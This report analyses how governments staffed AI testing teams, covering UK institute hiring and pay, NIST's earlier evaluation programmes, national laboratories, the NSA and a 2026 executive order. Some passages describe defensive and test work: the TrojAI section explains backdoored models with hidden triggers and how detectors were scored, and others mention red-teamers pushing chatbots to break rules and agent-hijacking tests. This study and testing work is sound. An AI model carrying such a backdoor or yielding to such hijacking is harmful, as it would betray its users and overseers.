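No published study seems to have measured how long an ordinary engineer needs to become a useful tester. The nearest evidence is *A starter guide for Evals*, which Apollo Research first shared in November 2023. It said that testing needed less background knowledge than many other fields and that newcomers could contribute very early. Most projects at the time depended on getting fairly simple tasks done quickly. Apollo wanted more people to enter the field, which may have made it optimistic.

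The guide also describes a skill that was harder to teach, a "feeling for the model", or a sense of how it would react to different prompts and what it did well or badly. Apollo's staff found this knowledge hard to write down or pass on to less experienced colleagues, and recommended spending a lot of time with models.

A good machine learning engineer could probably run and adapt existing tests within weeks, but might need several months to learn to tell whether the model or the set-up had caused a failure. A security tester would already know how to attack a computer system but would have to learn how models behave. These rough guesses suggest a delay of months, not years. If ten engineers work at half speed for their first four months, they lose 20 person-months, or two months of the full team's work.

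That estimate assumes someone experienced is there to help. Apollo thought newcomers who learned by doing a project were more likely to succeed with a mentor, though it knew of good work done without one. A team of only beginners could spend months on mistakes that an experienced tester would spot in a day. So the first few experienced recruits were probably much harder to replace than the next 20.

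Some important staff did not come from AI safety. J.J. Allaire, who created the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, had worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular open-source tools for data analysis and publishing. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) described his job as leading Inspect's development. Much of the institute's influence on other testing teams comes from Inspect. But Allaire was an unusually accomplished engineer, so his success does not show what an average engineer could have done.

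Thomas Broadley had a more ordinary background, having worked as a software developer for four and a half years before he joined ARC Evals and began working on dangerous capability tests. His case shows that a general programmer could move into the work, though he did so inside an alignment organisation and came to see better tests as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. If a government had then hired him, anyone counting its staff would have placed him in the safety community, even though he had learned many of his skills elsewhere.

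By September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute did not require a background in alignment for at least one of its core testing teams. In its *Misuse Red Team* advert, the institute asked for hands-on research experience with language models, publications and clean research code. It listed alignment experience as a possible extra, alongside experience of attacking "any kind of system". Three years earlier, far fewer people outside the safety community and the AI companies could have met the main requirement.

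### Pay

The table compares the AI Security Institute's pay with some alternatives. The company figures come from Levels, a salary-tracking site, as reported in Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). The director's salary comes from the institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, advertised the data science post.

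| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| UK institute, red team, lowest level | £65,000–£75,000 |
| UK institute, red team, middle level | £105,000–£115,000 |
| UK institute, red team, highest level | £145,000 |
| UK institute, director | £100,000–£162,500 |
| Alan Turing Institute, national security data scientist | £57,000–£62,000 |
| US government, top of the ordinary scale | $195,200 |
| OpenAI, software engineer | $238,000–$1.34 million |
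| Meta, software engineer | $212,000–$3.7 million |

The UK institute had already stretched the civil service's rules to reach these salaries. At the highest level, a technical allowance of £70,395 brings the base salary of £74,605 up to £145,000 (roughly $189,000). The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, worth about £21,600 a year. Even so, OpenAI's lowest figure is about a quarter higher than £145,000. It is also higher than the American ceiling, which IFP used as the typical technical salary in its cost estimate.

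The company figures are higher than the pay many recruits gave up. They probably include shares, and American technology companies usually pay more than employers in London. A research director leaving DeepMind might take a large pay cut, but a junior researcher leaving a university might get a raise. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages, but did not say how many.

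### Whether concern about AI risk made up for low pay

A common argument is that people from the safety community accepted low government pay because they feared what advanced AI might do. Geoffrey Irving's *Why I joined AISI* supports this. He wrote that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and coordinate. He thought he could achieve more at the institute than in a company's safety team, because technical work close to policy was especially short of senior researchers. He also worried that safety work inside companies can speed up AI development. All but one of the many people he asked for advice favoured the institute.

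Irving did not mention pay, and every reason he gave depends on thinking that advanced AI is dangerous. He was also trying to recruit readers, so he had little reason to dwell on the drawbacks. More importantly, testing was not his main job. When deciding whether to join, he asked what he would do there if others were already covering evaluations. He spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. The institute gained a leading alignment researcher because he was concerned about AI risk, but hiring him did not fill a large gap in testing.

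Leung took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI, according to Perrigo's *Jade Leung*. She told him that decisions about AI should be made by a body that represents the public and is outside the companies developing the technology. Someone with no particular fear of catastrophe could agree. The institute also offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and a direct connection to the prime minister's office, which could all attract an ambitious researcher who was not very worried about AI.

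These accounts come from people who accepted the job, so comparing acceptance rates would be a better test. Suppose the institute had offered 40 jobs to people from the safety community and 40 similar jobs to other qualified candidates, and 20 of the first group and 10 of the second had accepted. Filling 20 posts would then have taken 40 offers to people from the community or 80 to other candidates. Only the institute could have the records to make this comparison.

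The government could also have tried to attract researchers with higher pay instead of relying on their concern about AI. Paying each of the 23 researchers in February 2024 an extra £200,000 a year would have cost £4.6 million annually, less than 5% of the taskforce's initial £100 million. The main obstacle would have been political, because many of these civil servants would have earned more than the prime minister. The government therefore depended on the safety community partly because it chose not to pay more.

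### The Incubator for AI

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a unit in the same department, is a rough comparison. It builds AI tools for the civil service, such as one that summarises responses to public consultations. It needs AI engineers but has no mission to prevent catastrophic risk. If the institute's mission helped it recruit, the Incubator should have found hiring harder.

The Incubator grew slowly. It began with 30 employees in November 2023 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). In September 2024 it had 43, against a target of 70, according to a minister's answer (Parallel Parliament, 2024, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*). By July 2026 it had about 60 (Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, *About us*, archived). It added about 30 people in those 32 months, while the UK institute's technical team grew by about 70 in the 30 months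 after May 2024.

The Incubator also underspent, using £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, according to a Fudzilla report citing the Financial Times. After a freedom of information request, the department said the underspend was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment".

But salaries for unfilled jobs explain only part of the missing £7 million. The Incubator's average salary was £67,300, so each employee might have cost about £95,000 including pension and tax. Filling all 27 vacancies for the whole year would have cost about £2.6 million. The other £4.4 million may have been for projects that the missing staff would have run, but the published figures don't show whether it was.

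The comparison has other weaknesses. The institute could offer technical staff much more than the Incubator's average salary, which might explain some of the institute's faster growth. The Incubator had also paused recruitment before the July 2024 general election, and a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament shows that it had not restarted by 10 October. In January 2025 the unit merged into the Government Digital Service, according to its official page, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*. These disruptions might have slowed hiring at any new team.

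Nearly 250 people reportedly applied for some of the Incubator's later vacancies. If that is right, the unit attracted plenty of interest but struggled to find suitable people or get them through the hiring process. The department denied having hiring problems and said recruiting the best people can take time. The Incubator's experience is therefore weak evidence that concern about AI risk made up for low pay, and better evidence that government hiring is slow even with many applicants.

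### Finding and vetting people quickly

Frontier AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission. British law normally requires the civil service to hire through fair and open competition, which takes much longer. The commission can allow exceptions, and Owen, its interim chief executive, wrote in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that some were necessary because the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in fields such as AI.

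In 2024 the commission began a trial of "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people by exception, within agreed limits on the type of role and the interviews. The trial probably made later hiring easier, but it came too late to explain how the taskforce assembled its first researchers in the summer of 2023.

Personal networks made it easier to recognise good candidates. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said that name-blind applications and standard interview panels can make specialised technical talent harder to spot. Members of a small research community already know whose work is good. An official without those contacts could have asked university researchers or used practical tests, but that would have taken longer. Wallich now helps run a fellowship at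 Constellation, an AI safety nonprofit, so he has a professional interest in this problem.

Security vetting limited the staff the safety community could supply. Everyone on the red team needs a criminal record check and basic clearance before starting, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. According to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, applicants for one chemical and biological research post had to be able to pass Developed Vetting, the highest common level of British clearance, which was largely restricted to UK nationals. An American from a Berkeley nonprofit could not normally have filled that post, however skilled. The government needed people from elsewhere for such work, whether or not the safety community existed.

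### Whether the shortage has eased by 2026

A new testing team now has much less to build. The AI Security Institute made its evaluation software, Inspect, public in May 2024, and a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. The playbook also covers the systems around a test, such as safe places to run untrusted code. AI agents can write much of the remaining software, so a team needs fewer engineers for routine work.

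Judgement is harder to replace. IFP pointed out that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. AI agents can do some of this reading, but someone still has to check their conclusions. In July 2026 the UK institute, despite having many experienced staff and its own software, found that its limits on computing had been hiding much of what models could do. Teams that use public tools also still need security experts and biologists to write harder tasks.

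More people now have the basic skills, because many engineers have spent the past few years building AI agents for ordinary companies. Governments therefore depend less on alignment organisations than they did in 2023, but these engineers are expensive to hire. The experience that qualifies them to test frontier models also qualifies them for jobs at the companies that build those models, and the UK institute's ordinary pay still stops at £145,000.

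## NIST's earlier measurement programmes as an alternative base

NIST had been testing what people now call AI for more than 30 years when the Commerce Department put the US institute inside it. Its staff had compared systems for speech recognition, search, translation and face recognition. Moving some of them to work on frontier models would have reduced the number of people NIST had to recruit from outside. How much this would have reduced the need for people from the safety community depends on how much of the new work the existing staff had the skills to do.

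### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's face recognition tests are its best-known AI evaluations. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the tests grew out of the Defense Department's work against drug trafficking. NIST at first tested government-funded prototypes and later opened the tests to companies worldwide.

To have face recognition software tested, a developer sends NIST a compiled program that hides how the software works. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photographs the developer has never seen, and does not train or adjust it. Taking part is free, apart from the cost of fitting the software to NIST's interface. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. The main database held 26.6 million photographs, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people.

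In the "one-to-many" test, the software receives a new photograph and searches the database for the same person. NIST calculates two error rates:

- The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them.
- The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody anyway.

The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the user sets the threshold a score must reach to count. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Detectives with a photograph from a crime scene can set the threshold at zero and check 50 candidates by hand. An office looking for duplicate driving licence applications can't check that many, so it needs a high threshold and has to accept more misses.

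NIST calculated each miss rate from the same 154,549 searches. The lowest rate, for a Microsoft algorithm searching a smaller database of 640,000 people, was 0.038%, or 58 misses. Staff then examined the failures. Some misses involved people who had aged or had bruised faces, which are fair tests of the software. Others involved photographs that showed no face or were labelled as the wrong person. In one test of an algorithm from NEC, a Japanese electronics company, removing unsuitable and mislabelled images cut the miss rate from 0.31% to 0.13%, so more than half of the apparent errors had come from the data. Testers of frontier models also need to examine failures before they trust a score.

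Repeating the tests also showed how quickly the technology was improving. NIST (2018) reported that the share of failed searches fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The 0.2% can only apply to the best algorithms, because NIST found very large differences between developers, although IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed it to all the algorithms together.

NIST used to run its facial recognition tests every two to four years, but companies wanted results more often as the software improved. In 2017 it began accepting some algorithms at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that NIST had tested more than 300 one-to-many algorithms from over 100 developers by February 2023.

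These companies take part voluntarily. Patrick Grother, who led the tests, told IAPP that vendors "generally have no idea how effective their algorithms are" compared with their rivals'. A good result also helps them win customers. NIST had therefore shown that a public body without legal powers could persuade most of an industry to submit its software, as the US institute must also do.

### Search, speech, translation and hidden backdoors

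NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search systems, since 1992. Each research team receives the same documents and questions and returns a ranked list of documents for every question. Checking a million documents against each of 50 questions would take 50 million judgements, so NIST collects the documents that each team ranked highest and asks human assessors to judge only those. If that leaves 1,500 documents per question, the assessors make 75,000 judgements. The best systems became roughly twice as effective in TREC's first six years. TREC also gave NIST long experience of organising human graders, who are needed to assess open-ended answers in tests of frontier models.

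NIST's speech recognition tests date from the late 1980s. Their main measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a transcript of a 100-word passage has three wrong words, one missing and one extra, its error rate is 5%. In translation, NIST scored systems from 0 to 1 on how closely their output matched translations by people. In the 2005 Arabic-to-English test, Google came first with about 0.51, and the runner-up scored about 0.47.

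TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors, brought NIST closer to the problems of frontier models. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, launched it in 2019. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, it might read road signs correctly unless a sign has a certain sticker on it. NIST prepared large sets of models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted software to identify the ones that had them. NIST then ran the software on models that the teams had not seen.

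For each model, the software gave a probability *p* that the model had a backdoor. The penalty was −ln *p* if the model had one and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not, and the software's score was the average penalty. Software that always answered 50% would score 0.69, and the programme's target was half that, about 0.35. Being 99% sure and wrong about a model brought a penalty of 4.6, so confident errors raised the average sharply.

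TrojAI's early rounds used models that classify images, and later ones added models that process text. The programme therefore gave some NIST staff practical experience of training and examining neural networks. However, NIST knew which models had backdoors because its own team had prepared them, whereas testers of a frontier model have no comparable record of what it can do to check their results against.

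### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for one. The framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (deciding who is responsible), "map" (working out where a system could cause harm), "measure" (assessing those risks) and "manage" (acting on the results).

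NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations measure their risks but does not supply test questions, scoring or a pass mark. Two companies could follow it carefully, use completely different tests, and still not know whether their models could help someone make a nerve agent. By writing it, NIST gained contacts across the AI industry and experience in getting people with different interests to agree, but the staff involved got little practice in testing models. Elham Tabassi, who led the work, became the first chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute.

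It has also made NIST's neutrality harder to maintain. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In March 2026, NIST listed a revised version among its forthcoming work. Face recognition error rates are much easier to keep out of such disputes.

### Money, staff and buildings in 2023

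NIST had $32.4 million for AI research in fiscal year 2022, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022). That was about 1.3% of the $2.55 billion that federal agencies reported for such research, but more than three times what Congress later gave the US institute each year. For fiscal year 2023, the administration requested $46.8 million for NIST's AI research.

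NIST doesn't seem to have published a count of its AI staff from that time. If each person cost between $300,000 and $450,000 a year, including overheads, $32.4 million would have paid for 72 to 108 people. The real number may have been lower, because some of the money probably went to equipment and grants. The research also included robotics and computing hardware, so only some of these people could have helped test a language model. NIST as a whole had about 3,400 employees in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

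NIST was not expecting much more money for AI. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2023) described a request for an extra $20 million in 2024, to be shared between AI, quantum science, biotechnology and communications. Even if AI had received all of it, the increase would have been much smaller than the £100 million Britain initially gave its taskforce.

NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. Physics World's *From 'national treasure' to 'failing facilities'* reported a National Academies finding that about two-thirds of its facilities fell below acceptable standards. Szakal put the resulting productivity loss at 10% to 40% and listed frequent power cuts and trouble recruiting and keeping staff. Much of this matters less for AI evaluations than for delicate physics experiments, since testers can rent computers elsewhere. But leaking buildings would probably still count against NIST for an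 engineer choosing between it and a technology company.

Building a large testing team at NIST by hiring new staff would have carried a further risk, because the newest members would have been the easiest to dismiss. In February 2025, Fortune relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees, mainly people still in their probationary period, which usually lasts a year.

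### What NIST's own staff built after 2023

Two parts of NIST have tested AI since the US institute opened: the institute itself and the Information Technology Laboratory, home of the older programmes. According to NIST, the laboratory was running ARIA and GenAI in March 2026. Its projects give some idea of what NIST would have produced without outside specialists in frontier models.

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) began in 2024. Its leaders specialised in fields such as linguistics, computer science, psychology and data annotation, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*. Rumman Chowdhury, briefly one of the UK institute's senior recruits, co-wrote the evaluation plan for ARIA's pilot. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

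The pilot used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. In one task, a chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, with spoilers representing private, proprietary or dangerous information. The other tasks were planning meals around dietary needs and planning a journey. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with "red teamers" who tried to make them break the rules, and with people using them normally.

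Reviewers labelled 508 conversations, and the people who had talked to the chatbots filled in questionnaires. The table gives example scores from the full report by NIST (2025). Higher scores mean more risk, and the maximum is 10. The columns can't be compared because each covers a different application and task.

| Test | Journey planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
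| Red team | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Normal use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each column, the overall score equals the worst of the three results. The red-team and normal-use scores average the reviewers' judgements and the users' impressions. For the TV chatbot in normal use, reviewers gave 3.58 and users gave 5.00, which average 4.29. This is a sensible way to test whether people can rely on a chatbot, but it would work badly for instructions on making a weapon, because most users could not tell whether the instructions were correct.

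ARIA's red-teaming resembles the safeguard tests the two institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, ARIA did not try to measure what a model knows about pathogens, and an application can keep every spoiler secret while running on a model that knows a great deal about them. ARIA was also slower. NIST planned to finish the pilot's testing in autumn 2024 and published the report in November 2025, whereas the institutes published their Sonnet results four weeks after the model's release.

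GenAI, the laboratory's other main programme, covers AI-generated text, images, audio and code. Some teams try to generate convincing material and others try to detect it, much as in NIST's older competitions. This work is useful against fraud and deepfakes but has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. Outside organisations provide private datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes the scores. NIST (2026) planned in its road map to include hundreds of tasks eventually, but the platform opened with three. Models had to interpret measurements from a quantum device, check whether software had correctly identified genetic variants, and decide whether frames from a video showed a public safety emergency.

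At launch, the only results were for "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Test Results* gave it an average error rate of 56% on the genetics task (95% confidence interval: 55% to 57%). This averages the rates of two kinds of error, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an error rate of 50%. The example model did worse than that, and was presumably included to show how the results would look, not how well good models perform. NIST's *FAQs* warned against expecting similar results on other tasks.

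A private set of chemistry or hacking questions would fit AITE's design quite well, because the questions would stay sealed and NIST already reports statistical uncertainty. But the platform protects its data only as controlled unclassified information, so it can't suitably host classified tests. It also publishes its results, which would be unwise for some findings about weapons. Its road map covers comparing submitted models on equal terms, but not trying to draw out abilities that a model doesn't readily show.

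### Whether NIST needed only money and a mandate

A supporter of NIST could argue that it had most of what a testing body needs. Its staff knew how to keep test data secret, measure uncertainty and treat competing companies fairly. They had also kept up with big changes in technology. When face recognition moved to neural networks, NIST could keep the same basic test because the test had never depended on how the software worked. TrojAI showed that NIST's staff could do practical machine learning. On this view, NIST did little frontier testing before 2023 because nobody had asked or paid it to.

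The US institute's own work partly supports this. According to NIST, the institute built an imitation of Google's office software, with thousands of realistic files, to test whether attackers could take control of an AI agent. It also drafted guidance on automated evaluations and wrote about the statistics behind them. Such work could evidently be done at NIST, but the institute had recruited Paul Christiano and other specialists by then, so its record doesn't show what NIST's existing staff could have done alone.

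The argument against using NIST's earlier programmes as a base is that their methods relied on developers wanting high scores. A face recognition company has a strong incentive to tune its software before submitting it, so NIST can test the software as submitted and measure its capability fairly. An AI company gains nothing from showing how well its model could help a terrorist, so the testers have to do the tuning themselves. A dangerous capability evaluation that followed NIST's rule against altering the software would therefore be misleading.

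In the dispute over Christiano, Divyansh Kaushik contrasted careful measurement with hypothetical risks. That contrast is less convincing for cyberattacks, where a test can have a clear right answer, than for deception and loss of control, where researchers in 2023 had hardly begun to agree on what to measure.

The missing skills may have mattered more than their share of the jobs suggests. Suppose a team of 20 needed eight people for statistics, grading, software and reporting, eight who understood weapons or hacking, and four for elicitation. NIST could probably have transferred the first eight, and other agencies might have lent the next eight. That would have filled 16 of the 20 jobs, but without good elicitation the team's scores could have been precise but much too low. If two experienced testers could have trained two beginners, finding those two testers would have made the other 18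 people far more useful.

ARIA and AITE are only weak evidence that NIST's existing staff could not have learned elicitation, because testing for dangerous capabilities was the US institute's job rather than part of those programmes. Even so, NIST's staff were much better prepared to run and score a test than to get the best performance out of a model. With funding, NIST could have hired people with that skill, but in 2023 most of them worked for AI developers or in the safety community.

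## National laboratories, defence and intelligence agencies as alternatives

NIST was short of people who understood weapons and hacking, but other parts of the US government employed thousands of them. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, employs professional hackers. These agencies and laboratories could have replaced the safety community's recruits only if they also had people who could get the best performance out of a frontier model, or could quickly train staff to do so.

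The useful facts about each supplier are what it had, what it lacked and when it first tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The date matters because people often mistakenly credit an agency with testing capacity just because it has joined a taskforce or received an order to test.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Department of Energy's 17 laboratories ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2024, according to the department's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department. They also had classified knowledge of nuclear weapons that no alignment organisation could offer. American law treats information about the design of these weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. Testers without clearance cannot check whether a model's answers about it are right, so the government needed the laboratories for nuclear risks whoever else it hired.

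President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave the department 270 days to plan its tools for evaluating models and its testbeds, the computers, data and software on which researchers can run tests. On the deadline, 26 July 2024, the White House announced that the department had expanded its testbeds and was using them to evaluate models. By then Britain had been testing unreleased models for more than five months. But the order had asked only for a plan, to be carried out as far as the department's money allowed, so the slower pace is weak evidence of what the laboratories could have done with a budget like Britain's.

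Testing for nuclear risks began earlier, in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, started checking whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The Commerce Department announced Paul Christiano's appointment to the US institute that month, so the institute had hardly any testers who could have helped. Anthropic had its own team for testing dangerous abilities, and public accounts do not show how it and the agency divided the work. The government evidently did not need to employ frontier specialists itself for this test, but it may have relied on Anthropic's safety staff.

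In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the partners had also built a safeguard, a software classifier to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones in conversations. It was right 96% of the time in early tests.

Laboratory staff have also gained experience by using frontier models in their research. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. People who use a model every day learn some of what a tester needs to know about it. Few laboratory scientists could have had that experience with the leading models in 2023.

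### The agreement with Commerce

In 2024 the Energy and Commerce departments agreed how to divide the testing. An Energy official signed the agreement on 22 July and NIST's director signed it on 22 August.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, Energy also tests | Energy tests |
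| Cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

Commerce would also negotiate with AI companies on behalf of both departments for access to models. In return, Energy would try to get Commerce's testers time on supercomputers and, for those with clearance, on classified cloud systems.

The agreement left the subjects that depended most on experience with frontier AI, such as loss of control, to the US institute. This fits the view that the laboratories lacked people for this work, though the departments may have been following the roles Biden's order gave them. The agreement was not legally binding and committed no money or staff. Each department would pay its own costs, so a laboratory that lent scientists for a joint test had to cover the cost from its existing budget.

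### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the US institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it would chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop new evaluations and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

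Supporters of the laboratories could point out that TRAINS relied on its members for subject knowledge and facilities, and that testing of AI models for nuclear risks began before the taskforce existed. However, the laboratories had more than a year after Biden's order to organise such a group themselves, and a body with its own frontier AI team did it instead.

The institute's role as chair is weak evidence of who had the skills, because a government can choose a chair for administrative reasons, and the institute was already the companies' main contact on testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, is better evidence of what the institute brought to the taskforce. Developers often gave it models with some or all safeguards removed, and evaluators from other agencies could join its tests. Its agreements with developers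 also allowed testing in classified facilities. Other agencies could therefore get access to these models through the institute without each negotiating its own agreement.

A long list of members can make such a taskforce look bigger than it is. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). If all ten laboratories sent two people for one day a week each, the 20 laboratory members would do the work of four full-time staff.

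Dividing the credit for a joint test is harder still, because a group's share of the work doesn't show how much the test depended on it. Suppose a test of a model's nuclear knowledge takes 100 working days. Laboratory scientists spend 70 writing questions and grading answers, and frontier specialists spend 30 preparing the model. Without the specialists, the model's score might be far too low, and without the scientists, nobody could tell whether its answers were correct. Losing either group would ruin most of the test, even though the specialists did only 30% of the work.

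TRAINS therefore supports the view that the laboratories needed a frontier AI team to work with, but it does not show that the team had to come from the safety community. Engineers from a commercial AI company could have arranged access and prepared the models, if the government had been able to hire them. No test results seem to have been published under the taskforce's name, so outsiders cannot check how much its members did.

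### The Pentagon and its research centres

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office bought much of its testing from outside. In February 2024 Scale AI announced a contract to build tests of language models for military use. The office also ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried out three models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. The office reported in January 2025 that they had found more than 800 possible faults.

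These tests checked whether a model was reliable enough for the armed forces to use, not whether it had dangerous abilities. The White House had a similar purpose in spring 2026, when its cyber office discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for use by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The contracts do show that the Pentagon could buy testing from suppliers outside the alignment organisations. It could presumably have bought dangerous capability evaluations too, but in 2023 few suppliers had built one.

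MITRE is the best-known operator of federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), nonprofit bodies that do technical work for a sponsoring agency. In February 2025 its researchers published *OCCULT*, a method for testing whether language models could help with real cyberattacks. In one of its tests, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods.

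*OCCULT* is good evidence that an FFRDC could build a dangerous capability evaluation. But it appeared a year after Britain announced it was testing unreleased models, and by then MITRE could learn from what other testers had published. Its best-known result also came from multiple-choice questions, which need much less elicitation than a test that requires a model to break into a computer.

### The NSA and GCHQ

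The NSA set up its AI Security Center in September 2023, about a month before the Biden administration announced the US institute. The centre brought together work the agency was already doing. According to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*, its purpose was to understand threats to AI systems and help the armed forces and their suppliers use more secure ones. Protecting a model from attackers requires different tests from finding out whether the model could carry out an attack itself.

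A White House memorandum of October 2024 also gave the centre 120 days, until late February 2025, to develop rapid classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Outsiders do not know whether it succeeded. In June 2026 another presidential order told the NSA and two other agencies to develop a classified cyber benchmark, perhaps because the NSA had never finished the earlier tests or because they had become too easy for newer models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a Stanford report's warning that tests meant to last for years were becoming too easy within months.

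By 2026 the NSA had direct experience of frontier models. In April, it and the US institute were among the few agencies with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that NSA staff were using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

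This is close to what a cyber tester does, and it gives hackers a way to learn elicitation without working at an AI company or alignment nonprofit. It may also give the agency mixed motives. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills has good reason to measure them accurately, but less reason to tell the public or the developer everything it finds.

In Britain, GCHQ had similar strengths, and its National Cyber Security Centre led work on international guidelines for secure AI in November 2023. A year later the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners included GCHQ, the UK institute and several universities. It started with about £8 million, less than a tenth of the taskforce's initial £100 million. GCHQ gave the UK institute an advisory board member and later an interim director, Adam Beaumont. Some of the institute's staff also came from the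 intelligence agencies, but no source gives a number.

The British government could have put the whole testing team inside GCHQ. That would have made classified work easier. It would also have reduced the team's dependence on the safety community, partly because GCHQ employs only British citizens and would have excluded many of its members. The UK institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and publish much of what they find. A secret team would have found it harder to attract researchers such as Geoffrey Irving, an American who wanted to influence the wider field.

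### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that made the security agencies responsible for testing frontier AI models for hacking capabilities. This is the closest thing to a real-world trial of the alternatives in this section, but it is only partial because the order leaves out biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three bodies 60 days to jointly develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. A model that scored above a threshold would be a "covered frontier model", and its developer could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners,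 such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The order lists several officials the director must consult on this, including the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but nobody from NIST. The three lead agencies had to consult NIST only when designing the system.

The order followed a dispute over who should test. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about this. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for each review, which Trump rejected. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, his adviser David Sacks said that the shorter 30-day period would let companies take part without delaying releases. Thirty days is easily enough for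 a quick automated test, but might not be enough for a thorough one with human experts.

### What the agencies delivered

| Task | Due | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmark and threshold | 1 August 2026 | Both exist, but their contents are secret |
| Voluntary framework for developers | 1 August 2026 | Complete, according to a White House official, but still unpublished on 10 September |
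| Early access to covered models | No date | No company named as a participant |

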